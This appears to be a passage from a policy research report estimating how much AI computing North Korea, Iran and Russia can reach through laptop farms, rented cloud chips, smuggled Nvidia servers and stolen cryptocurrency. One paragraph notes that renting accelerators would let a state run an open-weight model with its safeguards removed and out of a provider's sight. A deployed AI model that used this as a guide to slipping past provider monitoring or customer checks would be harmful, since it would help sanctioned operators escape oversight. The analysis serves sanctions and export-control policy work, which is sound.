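The Ohio indictment describes a scheme that ran from 2019 to about July 2025, earned roughly $3 million and affected more than 70 American companies. The two people arrested, Michael James Bostelle and Juan Cecilio Pena Carrillo, are American. Ten of the other defendants are in China, and the court has not released the names of the last two. Prosecutors allege that a third American, whom they have not charged, kept about two dozen company laptops online and moved more than $320,000 through accounts in false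 names (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*).

In Texas, the FBI searched or took other action at more than 40 homes between 21 and 25 September. The 187 devices include laptops and equipment for controlling computers remotely, so the homes had fewer than five laptops each on average. That fits the FBI's observation that the workers now use more laptop farms with fewer machines in each, so that one raid does less damage. It is unclear whether the Texas homes were connected to the Ohio defendants. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) says the Justice Department did not answer when asked.

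The security company CrowdStrike, which helped the FBI, expects the raids to have only a limited effect. Police had already raided nearly 30 laptop farms in 16 states in 2025, but the workers found new helpers.

### The warning about rented AI chips

In a 2024 study published by 38 North, Hyuk Kim of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies raised the possibility that a North Korean team could train a military model without importing anything. Export controls mainly cover physical goods, Kim argued, but cloud companies let customers use accelerators such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 over the internet.

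Such a team might not need the chips for long. Kim pointed out that it could fine-tune a model someone else had trained. A model that recognizes objects in civilian aerial photographs could learn to recognize military objects. North Korean researchers had already described a battle simulation in 2022. The simulation trained a program by trial and error, rewarding it for winning, for landing a high share of its artillery shells on the enemy and for surviving.

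Kim did not report that North Korea had rented any accelerators. Data Center Dynamics, which covered the study, added that the country could get access through shell companies, and noted that Kim had not accused any cloud provider of working with North Korea.

MSMT found that North Korean IT workers and hackers abroad commonly operate under the names of front companies, which also buy goods and launder money for the government bodies behind them. One of these companies may be an AI developer. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 the US sanctioned two Russians for laundering cryptocurrency, partly for a North Korean company called Amnokgang. Kim's study describes a Yalu River Technology Development Company that sells AI surveillance cameras and advertises research partnerships in about 20 countries. The two may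 be the same company, since Amnokgang is the Korean name of the Yalu River, but the shared name is not proof.

### Checking cloud customers

Kim recommended that governments warn cloud providers about North Korea and discuss stricter checks on new customers. A provider can compare a customer's name with sanctions lists, ask for identity documents and find out who owns a company. The job fraud suggests that these checks would often fail. A cloud provider may never speak to a small customer. Employers usually interview an applicant and then work with the employee for months, yet Chapman's clients deceived 309 American companies.

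The smaller bills would not attract attention either. Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model for 12 hours, which might adapt it to Korean technical text, would cost about $36 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier for renting an H200. Running a thousand agents for a year would cost about $19 million on 714 H200s, or about $1 million on 18 GB300s at twice the hourly price. A provider would probably ask questions about the $19 million order, but $1 million is an ordinary bill for a startup.

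Both orders fall below the threshold of the American licensing rule of November 2026. That rule also depends on where the customer has its headquarters, which front companies are set up to hide. The older ban on services has no threshold, but a provider cannot comply with it without knowing who its customer is.

The FBI warns employers that aggressive screening for North Korean workers carries an unusually high risk of rejecting honest applicants. Cloud companies run the same risk with small foreign customers, most of whom have nothing to do with North Korea. Checks that become stricter as an order grows seem more practical. They would make it hard to rent thousands of chips under a false name but would do little to stop a $36 job.

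### Confirmed and feared uses

The evidence is strong for some uses of foreign computing and almost absent for others.

| Use of foreign computing | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Working through employers' laptops abroad | Guilty pleas, seized machines |
| Using AI chatbots to create false identities | MSMT and AI companies describe it |
| Using foreign code-sharing and messaging services for hacking | MSMT gives several cases |
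| Breaking into another company's cloud account | MSMT describes it in the 2025 Bybit theft |
| Renting accelerators through a front company | Feared, with no confirmed public case |
| Running large numbers of AI agents on rented accelerators | Feared, with no confirmed public case |

MSMT describes a campaign in which North Koreans used tools such as ChatGPT to create false identities for job applications. Investigators learned of it because someone accidentally left files exposed on GitHub, an American code-sharing site.

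In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had banned accounts linked to the job fraud. Anthropic found that some workers depended on its model, Claude, to write code and professional English, so they were using it to do the jobs as well as to get them. Microsoft suspended 3,000 email accounts that the workers had created the same year. In 2026 CrowdStrike looked for the workers on its customers' networks and shared what it found with the FBI.

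These cases show North Koreans using foreign AI services as ordinary customers do, a few questions at a time. The provider runs the model, can read the requests and can refuse them. If North Korea rented accelerators instead, it could load an open-weight model, remove the safeguards and run it without an AI company monitoring the conversations.

North Korean hackers might also be able to run accelerators in cloud accounts they break into, at the victim's expense. They gained this kind of access in February 2025, when they entered the Amazon cloud account of the company that supplied wallet software to Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. They altered the screen on which Bybit's staff approved transfers and took about $1.4 billion. A victim would soon notice a large bill for accelerators, so this method would suit a short job better than a permanent one.

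### What stolen cryptocurrency could buy

The job fraud brings in far less than theft. MSMT attributes at least $1.19 billion in stolen cryptocurrency to North Korea in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than twice that combined total from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. The FBI blamed North Korea and put the loss at "more than $6 billion", according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) puts it at more than $6.3 billion. The FBI calls the hacking campaign TraderTraitor and also blames it for the Bybit theft.

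The table shows how much hardware each of four sums of money could buy and how many agents that hardware could run, based on the prices and serving rates given earlier for eight-chip H200 servers and 72-chip GB300 racks.

| Sum | Hardware it could buy | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000, sent home by the head of one team in Russia | 1 server | 11 |
| $17 million, earned through Chapman's laptop farm | 4 racks | 17,000 |
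| $175 million, the lowest estimate of IT wages reaching the government in 2024 | 48 racks | 200,000 |
| $6.3 billion, stolen from Binance | 1,750 racks | 7 million |

These are list prices for a buyer who can order openly, and they leave out buildings, electricity and smugglers' fees. North Korea would also have to divide the Binance money between accelerators and missiles and other weapons. But 1% of it, $63 million, would pay for 17 racks, so North Korea's lack of accelerators has little to do with money.

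### Why the money does not guarantee delivery

Stolen cryptocurrency worth $6.3 billion is hard to spend because every transfer appears on a public ledger, so investigators can follow the coins from one address to the next. The FBI published a list of the addresses involved and asked exchanges to block transactions from them. In the first days after the theft, the hackers moved the money through thousands of apparently automated transactions and converted most of it into ether, a widely traded cryptocurrency.

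In a smaller theft in March 2024, a North Korean developer working for the online game Munchables took $62.5 million in cryptocurrency. The services that could move it to other networks either limited the size of each transfer or imposed a 14-day wait. The thieves cashed out only $6,220, or 0.01%, and returned the rest the next day. MSMT concluded that they knew more about programming than about laundering. The group behind the Binance theft has much more experience, so it will probably keep a far larger share.

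North Korea can avoid part of the problem by paying in cryptocurrency. MSMT found that North Korean officials have used stablecoins, which hold a steady value against the dollar, in deals for military equipment and copper. A trader in accelerators might accept them too, but would first need to get the chips. A buyer who cannot go to court also has little protection if the trader takes the money and delivers old cards or nothing.

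An order this large would also be harder to hide than a single server, which someone could put in a shipment of ordinary computers. The 1,750 racks would contain 126,000 chips and draw about 245 MW, more than a repeat of the Grok 4 training run would need. North Korea would need a large new power supply and cooling plant, which satellites would have a good chance of spotting.

Renting chips is the more plausible use of the money because it avoids shipping, powering and cooling them. At $3 an hour, $6.3 billion would rent about 240,000 H200s for a year. Very few companies could supply that many, and all of them would want to know who was paying. A front company would do better to spend a few million dollars with several smaller providers.

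### Shutting it off

The computing that North Korea uses abroad is much easier to reach than anything inside the country, or than the Chinese and Russian links that connect it to the internet. American police can search a laptop farm in a Texas house. A cloud company can close an account within minutes, which stops every AI agent running on it, and can save the records for investigators.

Such activity is hard to detect. The Ohio scheme allegedly ran for about six years, and Chapman's clients deceived more than 300 companies. An AI operator who lost an account would need only a new account and a few hours to reload the model. But repeated closures would interrupt the work and raise its cost, especially for anyone trying to keep thousands of agents running.

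Enforcement also depends heavily on the country where the computers or helpers are. Argentina, Pakistan, Laos and Vietnam all acted after MSMT's 2025 report named people or teams there, according to *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026). Argentina froze assets and investigated an alleged money launderer, and Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger.

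China is less cooperative. In 2024, some MSMT governments gave Beijing most of their information about North Koreans and their helpers in China, including names, but China was still the workers' main base in the 2025 report. The US can sanction people in China and Russia but cannot arrest them there. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* announced sanctions on ten people there and one organization in October 2026. If North Korea rented accelerators from a Chinese or Russian company, foreign governments would have to persuade that company or its government to switch them off, and some Russian hosting firms refuse such requests as part of their business.

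## Iran's national AI computing project

Iran has openly tried to build a national AI computing system at home, while there is no sign of a similar effort in North Korea. It has obtained some modern Nvidia accelerators despite the sanctions. But the main data center has missed several deadlines, and there is no public count of its chips.

In November 2021 Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei urged Iran to become one of the world's top ten countries in AI. A later roadmap set a target date of 2032 and called for $8 billion of investment and 600,000 trained experts, according to Recorded Future's *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025). Most announcements since then have come from Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science and technology and a professor at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran.

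### Promises and deadlines

In December 2024 Afshin promised a prototype of a "national AI operating system" within six months. Iran also planned to open its first GPU data center in the Iranian year 1404 (March 2025 to March 2026), according to TV BRICS's *Iran plans to launch the country's first GPU-based data centre*. Data Center Dynamics noted that nobody had said which GPUs it would use. Two months later an assistant to Afshin raised the planned number to three "GPU farms", according to ANA's *Iran to Launch 3 GPU Farms to Develop AI* (2025). They were due to open in Tehran, on Kish Island and elsewhere by June 2025, with the Kish site reserved for the oil industry.

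Afshin unveiled the prototype of a national AI platform early, on 15 March 2025. About 100 researchers had built it with Sharif University, and its developers said it included language models, AI agents and applications for various industries. Afshin said at the launch that the GPU farm's equipment was already in place and would be working "within days", according to *Iran launches national AI platform, smart pathway*, an article by CISTC, an Iranian government body for scientific cooperation. CISTC's other article on the launch, *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*, credits an existing GPU farm with making the platform possible.

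Five months later Afshin was still promising to switch the GPUs on. ANA's *VP: Iran to Launch GPU Farm by October*, published on 12 August 2025, gives the deadline as early October. Iran Daily's undated *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* covers the same remarks, so its deadline was late September 2025. Both dates are probably translations of the start of the Iranian month of Mehr, which falls on 23 September. Afshin, speaking two months after Iran's June 2025 war with Israel, warned of a slight delay because of "the country's circumstances".

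| Promise | Deadline | Public evidence of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of the national system | June 2025 | Shown in March 2025 |
| Three GPU farms | June 2025 | Missed: in August officials were still promising the first |
| Public test version of the platform | September 2025 | None |
| National GPU farm | Late September 2025 | Equipment bought, according to Afshin, but no confirmed opening |
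| First GPU data center | March 2026 | Apparently the same project as the GPU farm |
| Final version of the platform | March 2026 | None |

Some organizations may have used the platform before its public release. In spring 2025, Afshin told members of parliament that 12 universities and nearly 20 companies had connected to it, according to CISTC's *VP: Robust AI infrastructure put in place in Iran*. He did not explain what they could run on it.

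The final deadline fell in the first weeks of the war with the United States and Israel, when Iran was also restricting internet access. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, published in July 2026, does not mention a working GPU farm. This is only weak evidence that none existed, because the shutdowns hid much of what was happening in the country. The war also damaged 44 scientific and higher-education centers, according to an Iranian official in Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026). Sharif University was hit too, but in late November it opened a center for AI in the energy industry, the state broadcaster reported in *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (2026). The announcement suggests that research has resumed, but it is not evidence that new chips have arrived.

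### Simorgh, university clusters and commercial clouds

Iran's best-documented AI hardware is the Simorgh supercomputer, which Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran opened in May 2021. The Telecommunication Infrastructure Company's *Iran inaugurates national "Simorgh" supercomputer* gives its speed as 30 petaflops (30 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) at 16-bit precision and 1 petaflop at the 64-bit precision that weather models and other scientific programs use. The 16-bit figure is the peak speed of about 30 H100s.

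Officials did not disclose which chips Simorgh used. A server with eight of Nvidia's A100s, then the leading accelerator, reaches up to 5 petaflops at 16 bits, according to CEITEC's *EXPERIENCE THE SPEED OF NVIDIA DGX*. Six such servers would match the claimed performance, but only with a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications. Without it, Iran would have needed 12 servers, or 96 chips. Simorgh filled 42 racks, so most of the machine was probably ordinary processors and storage.

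The speed is a government claim, and Data Center Dynamics' *Iran launches its most powerful supercomputer built with black market tech* noted that nobody had verified it independently. State media called Simorgh 100 times as powerful as earlier Iranian supercomputers, while the infrastructure company said it was about 12 times as powerful as the strongest one.

By October 2025 Amirkabir also had much newer chips. Amirkabir University of Technology's *The High Performance Computing Research Center (HPCRC)* (2025) describes the center as the only public provider of Nvidia H200s in Iran, with 60% of the country's high-performance computing market. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, so the embargo delayed its arrival in Tehran by no more than about a year and a half. The university does not say how many chips it has. They could be a separate purchase or the first part of the national GPU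 farm, since the plan was to put the first farm at a university.

Other universities rent out older or smaller hardware, and their price lists are fairly good evidence because they are aimed at paying customers:

- Isfahan University of Technology lists the V100, a data-center accelerator from 2017, along with RTX A6000 workstation cards and RTX 4090 gaming cards.
- IPM's *Pricing For Commercial And Business Usage*, from a research institute in Tehran, lists mostly gaming cards, from the GTX 980 Ti to the RTX 3090.
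- University of Qom's *High Performance and Cloud Computing Center @ UQ* lists two A40s, which have 96 GB of memory between them. That is just enough for a 150-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

Less is public about commercial clouds. The best known is ArvanCloud. The US sanctioned it in June 2023 for helping to build Iran's domestic network, according to The Record's *US Treasury sanctions Iranian cloud provider 'facilitating' Tehran censorship* (2023). Iran Watch's *Treasury Sanctions Iranian Company Aiding in Internet Censorship* explains that the sanctions also covered a Dubai affiliate that connected ArvanCloud to the global internet. ArvanCloud's stock of accelerators is unknown, but if Amirkabir's claim is correct, neither ArvanCloud nor its competitors were renting H200s to the public in October 2025.

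### How accelerators reach Iran

Iranian buyers get Nvidia chips through gray markets and have paid three times the world price for them, according to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips*. They cannot easily rent chips abroad, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not serve Iran. An EU report found that the hardware for Iran's AI systems came mainly from the United Arab Emirates, with some from China, Turkey and India, according to Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025).

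American court cases show how much equipment can reach Iran, although the clearest one concerns networking gear. In June 2026 police in California arrested Jamshid Ghomi, the owner of a computer networking company in Tehran. Prosecutors allege that he bought American equipment for more than a decade, making over 400 of the purchases through eBay and PayPal accounts, and sent it to Iran through intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates. His customers allegedly included Iran's nuclear agency and defense ministry. The US Department of Justice's *CEO of Iran Tech Company Arrested on Federal Charge* (2026) sets out the accusations, which no court has yet tested.

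The alleged shipments between 2014 and 2018 alone weighed more than 250 metric tons. An eight-chip H200 server weighs about 130 kg, so 250 tons is the weight of nearly 2,000 servers. Accelerators are much scarcer than network switches and are watched more closely by sellers, but a few dozen servers would be a small load for a smuggling network of that size.

In July 2025 American prosecutors charged an Iranian named Ostovari with using front companies to send electronics to Tehran, including "sophisticated computer processors", according to The Algemeiner's *Iranian National Charged in Plot to Subvert US Sanctions Against Islamic Republic* (2025). The processors could be accelerators or ordinary server chips. Iran Watch's *Iranian national pleads guilty in scheme to smuggle military related technology* reports that another defendant, named Dindar, pleaded guilty to a scheme that shipped American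 parts with military uses to Iran through a Chinese company.

Evidence of accelerator smuggling is firmer for China than for Iran. In one investigation, American authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. The US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* gives the destination as "China and Other Restricted Locations" and does not name Iran.

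No public evidence shows that Chinese accelerators have reached Iran, although a small delivery to an Iranian military laboratory could stay secret. Chinese companies have supplied Iran with a lot of other equipment, including Hikvision and Tiandy surveillance cameras and Huawei and ZTE systems for inspecting internet traffic. In May 2025 the two countries' technology ministers promised to cooperate more on AI. But Huawei's accelerators are scarce even in China, so Iran would have to compete with Chinese companies for them.

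### Electricity

Iran has large reserves of oil and gas but suffers frequent power cuts. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, an American think tank, told The National that the country lacks the steady power supply, modern grid and cooling that large data centers need. The war made the power shortage worse. Iran makes most of its electricity from gas, and it entered the first winter after the war with a third of its gas capacity lost, according to an Iran International headline.

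The electricity shortage is a much bigger obstacle to Iran's AI ambitions than to running the computing it probably has. A thousand H200s and their cooling would use about 1.5 MW, compared with the 450 MW that cryptocurrency mines in Iran reportedly used in 2021. As in North Korea, the government could keep a site that size running through blackouts but would struggle to power a frontier training run.

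### How much Iran could host

Without a chip count, the budget is the best guide to the largest plausible purchase. The National reported that the government had earmarked only $115 million for AI, although officials had spoken of $20 billion. The sum closely matches a January 2025 decision by Iran's National Development Fund to provide $15.6 million for AI projects at universities and research centers and another $100 million in loans. (Recorded Future also lists other AI budgets of $50 million to $100 million, which may overlap.)

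An eight-chip H200 server costs about $260,000 on the open market, or $780,000 at three times the price. If the whole $115 million went on servers, it would buy:

$115 million ÷ $780,000 ≈ 147 servers, or about 1,180 H200s

That is the high case. The low case counts only Simorgh, at its claimed speed, and a single H200 server at Amirkabir. The middle case assumes that a quarter of the money went to accelerators, since it also had to pay for research, software and buildings. The agent numbers use the earlier rate of 1.4 agents per H200.

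| Case | H200s or equivalent | Agents | Level of hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 | About 50 | A few copies of a leading open model |
| Middle | 300 | About 400 | Hundreds of agents |
| High | 1,180 | About 1,650 | The bottom of the "thousands" level |

The middle case is the best estimate, but the quarter is a guess. The low case overstates Simorgh's capacity, because its older chips would serve fewer agents than expected from their speed. The true total could be above the high case, which leaves out gaming cards and anything the armed forces or private companies bought with other money.

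Iran would gain more from newer hardware than from a bigger budget. Ten GB300 racks at three times the normal price would cost about $108 million and could run about 41,000 agents. There is no evidence that Iran has any of these racks. Soliman expects it to get only small batches of older chips, while Saudi Arabia and the Emirates buy the latest ones directly from the US.

Even in the high case, Iran could not train a frontier model, because repeating the Grok 4 run on 1,180 H200s would take about 33 years. Iran could train a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in about six weeks, if its engineers could keep all the chips working together. It would still be far behind neighboring Armenia, where a company plans to install more than 70,000 new Nvidia chips by the end of 2027, according to NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region's Largest AI Factory in Armenia*.

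### Independence from sanctions

At the March 2025 launch, Afshin argued that sanctions had come too late: "If they want to sanction us, Iran has already obtained this technology." Another official, Hamidreza Rabiei, said the platform used no foreign APIs (connections that let a program use a service on another company's computers) and would keep working if the internet went down.

Rabiei's claim is plausible, because people in Iran could reach a domestic server without any foreign link. But Afshin's claim is too broad, because Iran still needs foreign companies for its next chips and spare parts. Iran also builds on foreign software. The platform uses an open-source framework, and the Iranian company Part AI has published Persian versions of models from Meta and Google. GitHub, the American site where programmers share such software, blocked Iran from 2019 until GitHub got a US license in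 2021.

The government's plan to make its own chips is at a very early stage. Its Sahand project aims to produce extremely pure silicon wafers, the discs on which manufacturers build chips. Recorded Future found a facility of about 186,000 square meters under construction near a silica plant. Construction was visible by May 2024, before the government announced the project, so the facility may have another purpose. Even with perfect wafers, Iran would need a factory to turn them into accelerators, and it cannot obtain ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines.

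Recorded Future concluded in 2025 that economic isolation and heavy state control were almost certainly holding back Iranian AI. State control gets less attention than chips but may matter as much. Several government bodies compete to run AI policy. Officials created a National AI Organization in July 2024, but eight months later an Iranian news agency reported that they might dissolve it. Government projects also occupy many of the country's best researchers. Half of the people in Iran's startup community planned to emigrate, according to a 2021 survey.

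Iranian officials often answer such criticism with research rankings. In June 2026 Afshin put the country among the top 12 to 14 in "AI knowledge creation", according to Press TV's *Iran ranks among world's top 14 nations in AI knowledge creation* (2026). That is a real strength, but the ranking covers research output rather than computing. At the platform's launch, Hossein Asadi, who represented Sharif University in the project, admitted that Iran compared badly with its neighbors on AI indicators.

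The war year added evidence that the state uses foreign AI systems. Google caught Iranian government hackers using its Gemini model to write malicious software and plan phishing, and Recorded Future found in 2026 that others had used ChatGPT. Iran's security services have used a Russian facial recognition program since 2019. The hackers may have chosen Gemini and ChatGPT because they were better than the models available in Iran, but using them exposed the hackers to monitoring. They could have avoided that monitoring by running an open-weight model on Amirkabir's H200s.

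## Russia's AI data centers and the chips that fill them

Russia has several times as much AI hardware as Iran, and two of its companies train their own large language models. Sber, the country's largest bank, makes the GigaChat models, and the search company Yandex makes the Alice assistant. Public evidence accounts for between 9,000 and 20,000 H100-equivalents, most of which arrived after the US banned their sale to Russia. That is enough to run thousands of AI agents but far too little to train a frontier model. Imports seem to have fallen sharply since 2024.

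### Supercomputers from before the invasion

The accelerators Russia bought legally are the easiest to count. In November 2021, the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, included seven Russian machines, according to RUSSOFT's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021). Yandex owned three, Sber two, and the telecom company MTS and Moscow State University one each.

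Yandex published full specifications. Yandex's *Supercomputers* describes the largest machine, Chervonenkis, while ICT.Moscow's *Galushkin* (2021) and ICT.Moscow's *Lyapunov* (2021) describe the other two.

| Machine | Nvidia A100 chips | Memory per chip | Power | World rank, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | 1,592 | 80 GB | 583 kW | 19 |
| Galushkin | 1,088 | 80 GB | 330 kW | 36 |
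| Lyapunov | 1,096 | 40 GB | 323 kW | 40 |

The three machines have 3,776 A100s in total, which match about 1,180 H100s in peak speed at 16-bit precision. The four other Russian machines all ranked below Lyapunov. If each had been as fast as Lyapunov, together they would have added about 1,370 H100-equivalents. The true figure is probably much lower, since two of them ranked 241st and 294th.

Chervonenkis has since fallen from 79th on the TOP500 list in June 2025 (The Moscow Times, 2025) to 101st a year later (TOP500, 2026), although its measured speed is the same as in 2021. The ranking depends on owners submitting results, so it would miss a newer cluster that a company chose not to disclose. Russian companies treat information about their data centers as confidential, according to a Reuters article of 26 November 2026 that AsiaOne published as *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia*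 (2026).

The old machines are still useful for running models. Each server in Chervonenkis and Galushkin has eight 80 GB chips, the same memory as an H100 server, so it can hold a trillion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Together the two machines have 335 servers.

### The 1,111 servers from Mumbai

Russia's largest known purchase of banned AI chips went through an Indian drug company. Lin, Srivastava and colleagues reported in *How a Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Bloomberg, 2024) that the company, Shreya Life Sciences, exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024. They used records from two trade-tracking firms, ImportGenius and NBD.

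An XE9680 holds eight accelerators. Specifications for 998 of the servers listed Nvidia's H100, so those servers held 7,984 H100s if every slot was full. The other 113 could have held H100s or AMD's competing MI300X, which TechSpot gives as the alternative. Together, the 1,111 servers could hold up to 8,888 accelerators.

The servers reached India from Malaysia. Militarnyi's *Indian Pharmaceutical Company Linked to $300M Electronics Shipment to Russia* retells the investigation. Shipping documents listed Malaysia as the country of origin for at least 834 of the servers, and India imported 1,407 of the same model from there between March and August. The documents for the shipments from Malaysia to India named Dell subsidiaries as exporter and supplier, but this does not show that Dell knew where the servers would end up. Two companies called Main Chain and I.S. imported the servers into Russia.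 The servers have not been traced further, so it is not publicly known who runs them.

Shreya had been selling computers to Russia since September 2022, starting with equipment worth $750,000. Militarnyi describes this trade as legal for the Indian company, although the Dell servers were on American and EU lists of goods banned for export to Russia. Shreya and Hayers Infotech, a company registered at the same Mumbai address, together exported $434 million worth of technology to Russia, including about $300 million worth of the Dell servers.

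They cost an average of $260,000 each. Epoch AI's cost model gives about the same price for a server with eight of the newer H200s, so the Russian importers seem to have paid little more than the market rate. Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price. (Customs records may leave out commissions paid elsewhere, so the real markup could be higher.)

### A rough total

The only public count of a whole Russian company's GPUs comes from one anonymous source. Dobrynin (2025), in *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI*, quotes an AI expert close to Sber's team who said the bank had gathered around 9,000 GPUs since February 2022. Dobrynin's employer, the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, could not confirm the number, and the expert did not specify the GPU model. If all of them were A100s, they would have about as much computing power as 2,800 H100s.

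Some of Sber's 9,000 chips could be among the 8,888 from India, so adding the two figures might count the same hardware twice. The numbers are close and the periods overlap, but no public record connects Sber with Main Chain or I.S.

| Hardware | Date of evidence | Method | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex's three supercomputers | 2021 | Company specifications | 1,180 |
| Four other ranked supercomputers | 2021 | Upper limit from their ranks | At most 1,370 |
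| Sber's purchases since the invasion | February 2025 | One anonymous expert | 2,800 to 9,000 |
| Servers from Shreya | April–August 2024 | Trade records | 7,984 to 8,888 |

Counting only the Yandex machines and the confirmed H100s gives a cautious total of about 9,200. Adding every row at its maximum gives about 20,400. The true total could be higher still, because the table leaves out gaming cards, military purchases and any smuggling routes that journalists have not found. But some of the chips will have failed by now, and Dobrynin notes that Nvidia does not honor warranties on chips brought into Russia through gray imports.

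Even the higher total is only a little over 0.1% of the world's stock in January 2026. Microsoft alone bought nearly 500,000 GPUs in 2024. But the higher total is about 17 times the high estimate for Iran.

The number of agents these chips could run is harder to estimate, because Artificial Analysis measured H200s and most of Russia's known chips are H100s. The compressed weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro take up at least 800 GB, so they fit on one H200 server but need two H100 servers. If two H100 servers can do the work of one H200 server, the Indian shipments could run about 6,200 agents, and 20,400 H100s could run about 14,000. Both figures assume that the owners use the chips for nothing else.

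### What the chips could train

Suppose a single Russian developer got all 8,888 accelerators from India, all of them H100s, and ran them for 100 days at 40% utilization:

8,888 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Grok 4's training run in 2025 was about 16 times larger, and at the growth rate estimated earlier, the largest run of late 2026 would be about 160 times larger. Even 20,400 H100s would perform only about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, a seventh of Grok 4's total.

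The 8,888 chips could train a model the size of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on 30 trillion tokens in about two months. So Russia, unlike Iran, may have enough hardware to train a large modern model.

In practice, the result would probably fall well short of that. The developer would have to gather the chips in one place, connect them with a fast internal network and replace any that failed. The servers went to two importers and may have ended up with many customers.

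Russia has also lost many of the engineers who could do this work. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said around 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022, about a tenth of the country's total. According to Dobrynin, they included many of the people behind Kandinsky, Sber's image generator. In early 2025, models from Sber and Yandex ranked 12th and 17th out of 44 on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, which was respectable but below the leading American models.

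### The fall in imports since 2024

Parallel imports of GPU servers fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, and delivery times rose from two months to six, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). The figures come from Kodik, a Russian company, and need checking against other evidence because companies in the AI market may benefit when customers expect a shortage.

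The starting figure, in the thousands for 2024, is plausible. Shreya alone shipped 1,111 servers in five months, so one or two more suppliers of similar size would be enough to reach it. The figure for 2026 is harder to confirm.

Rising prices are consistent with a GPU shortage. The hardware seller Gigant reported that the average monthly cost of dedicated GPU infrastructure for AI rose 64% in a year, to 2.3 million rubles (about $28,000) in the first five months of 2026. Gigant also expects shortages and longer delivery times in 2027, according to CNews' *«Гигант — Компьютерные системы»: GPU-серверы становятся дефицитом из-за спроса на ИИ* (2026). But Gigant attributes the shortage to demand, and it has reasons to encourage customers to order early.

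Figures for the whole server market neither support nor contradict Kodik, because AI servers are such a small part of it that their imports could collapse without much effect on the overall count. Sales rose 30% to 180 billion rubles while the number of servers stayed the same, because memory and solid-state drives became much more expensive, according to CNews' *Российский парадокс* (2026). Russia imported 35,000 servers of all kinds in 2024, according to figures from the business outlet RBC in The Insider's *Sovereign cyberpunk*, so Shreya's shipments were about 3% of the total.

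Some companies may also have switched from importing complete servers to importing parts. The Insider used customs data to trace components for "Russian" servers to shell companies, many of them in Hong Kong. On paper, the parts often go to mid-sized resellers, but the final customers are often larger companies. Factories in Russia then assemble the servers around Intel and AMD processors. An accelerator imported this way might not appear in a count of GPU servers.

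At least some new Nvidia hardware has still reached Russia despite sanctions. Selectel, a Russian cloud company, expanded its range in 2025–2026 to include Nvidia's H200, H100 and RTX 6000 Pro, the last of which went on sale in 2025. Reuters takes the strongest view of the sanctions, stating that they have halted Russia's imports of the American chips needed to train AI models, but this is an overstatement if it means every chip.

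A sharp fall since 2024 is therefore likely, though Kodik's exact figures are uncertain. The effect of the fall also depends on which chips the remaining servers contain. Fifty servers with eight H200s each could run about 560 agents, while fifty of the newer B300 servers could run about 19,000, at the 384 sessions per server that SemiAnalysis tested. A few dozen of the newer servers could add more capacity for running agents than Russia gained from all of Shreya's shipments.

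### Electricity and places to build

Vladimir Putin told Sber's annual AI conference on 26 November 2026 that shortages of electricity, power grids and complex components were becoming bottlenecks in the technology race. He said removing them would take massive new investment.

Russian data centers of all kinds used about 2.6 GW in April 2024, about 1% of the national grid's generating capacity, according to a report in the newspaper Vedomosti that Computer Weekly's *In conflict* cites. That is only about two and a half times the IT power of Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus.

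The accelerators that outsiders know about can account for very little of the 2.6 GW. The 1,111 servers from India would draw about 11 MW at full load, and Yandex's three supercomputers about 1.2 MW. Much of the rest goes to ordinary business computing and government projects. The Insider found that government-affiliated customers ordered more than half of the data centers built in 2024. Russian law also requires telecom companies to store their users' traffic.

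Power is a problem for anyone building a large new data center. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, has said that the bank needs one of at least 200 MW, and ideally 300 to 400 MW. Repeating the Grok 4 training run on H100s would require close to that minimum.

By one estimate, Moscow had only about 50 MW of spare capacity for data centers. Kirill Solyev of the IT company Softline told Computer Weekly that finding a site for 60 MW can take up to three years. The head of T-Bank, a large bank, said that getting even two 50 MW sites is difficult. Developers are looking outside Moscow and St. Petersburg instead, but new design rules from March 2025 may slow them. Nikita Tsaplin, who runs the hosting company RUVDS, expects the rules to lengthen a typical project from about five years to seven.

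In interviews from July to September 2026, most Russian customers were looking for balanced systems to run models and agents rather than the largest GPU clusters, according to CNews' *Что происходит на российском рынке ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026). A hundred servers with eight H100s each would need about 1 MW plus cooling, and chips are a bigger obstacle than electricity for a site of that size.

### Chinese chips and Russian factories

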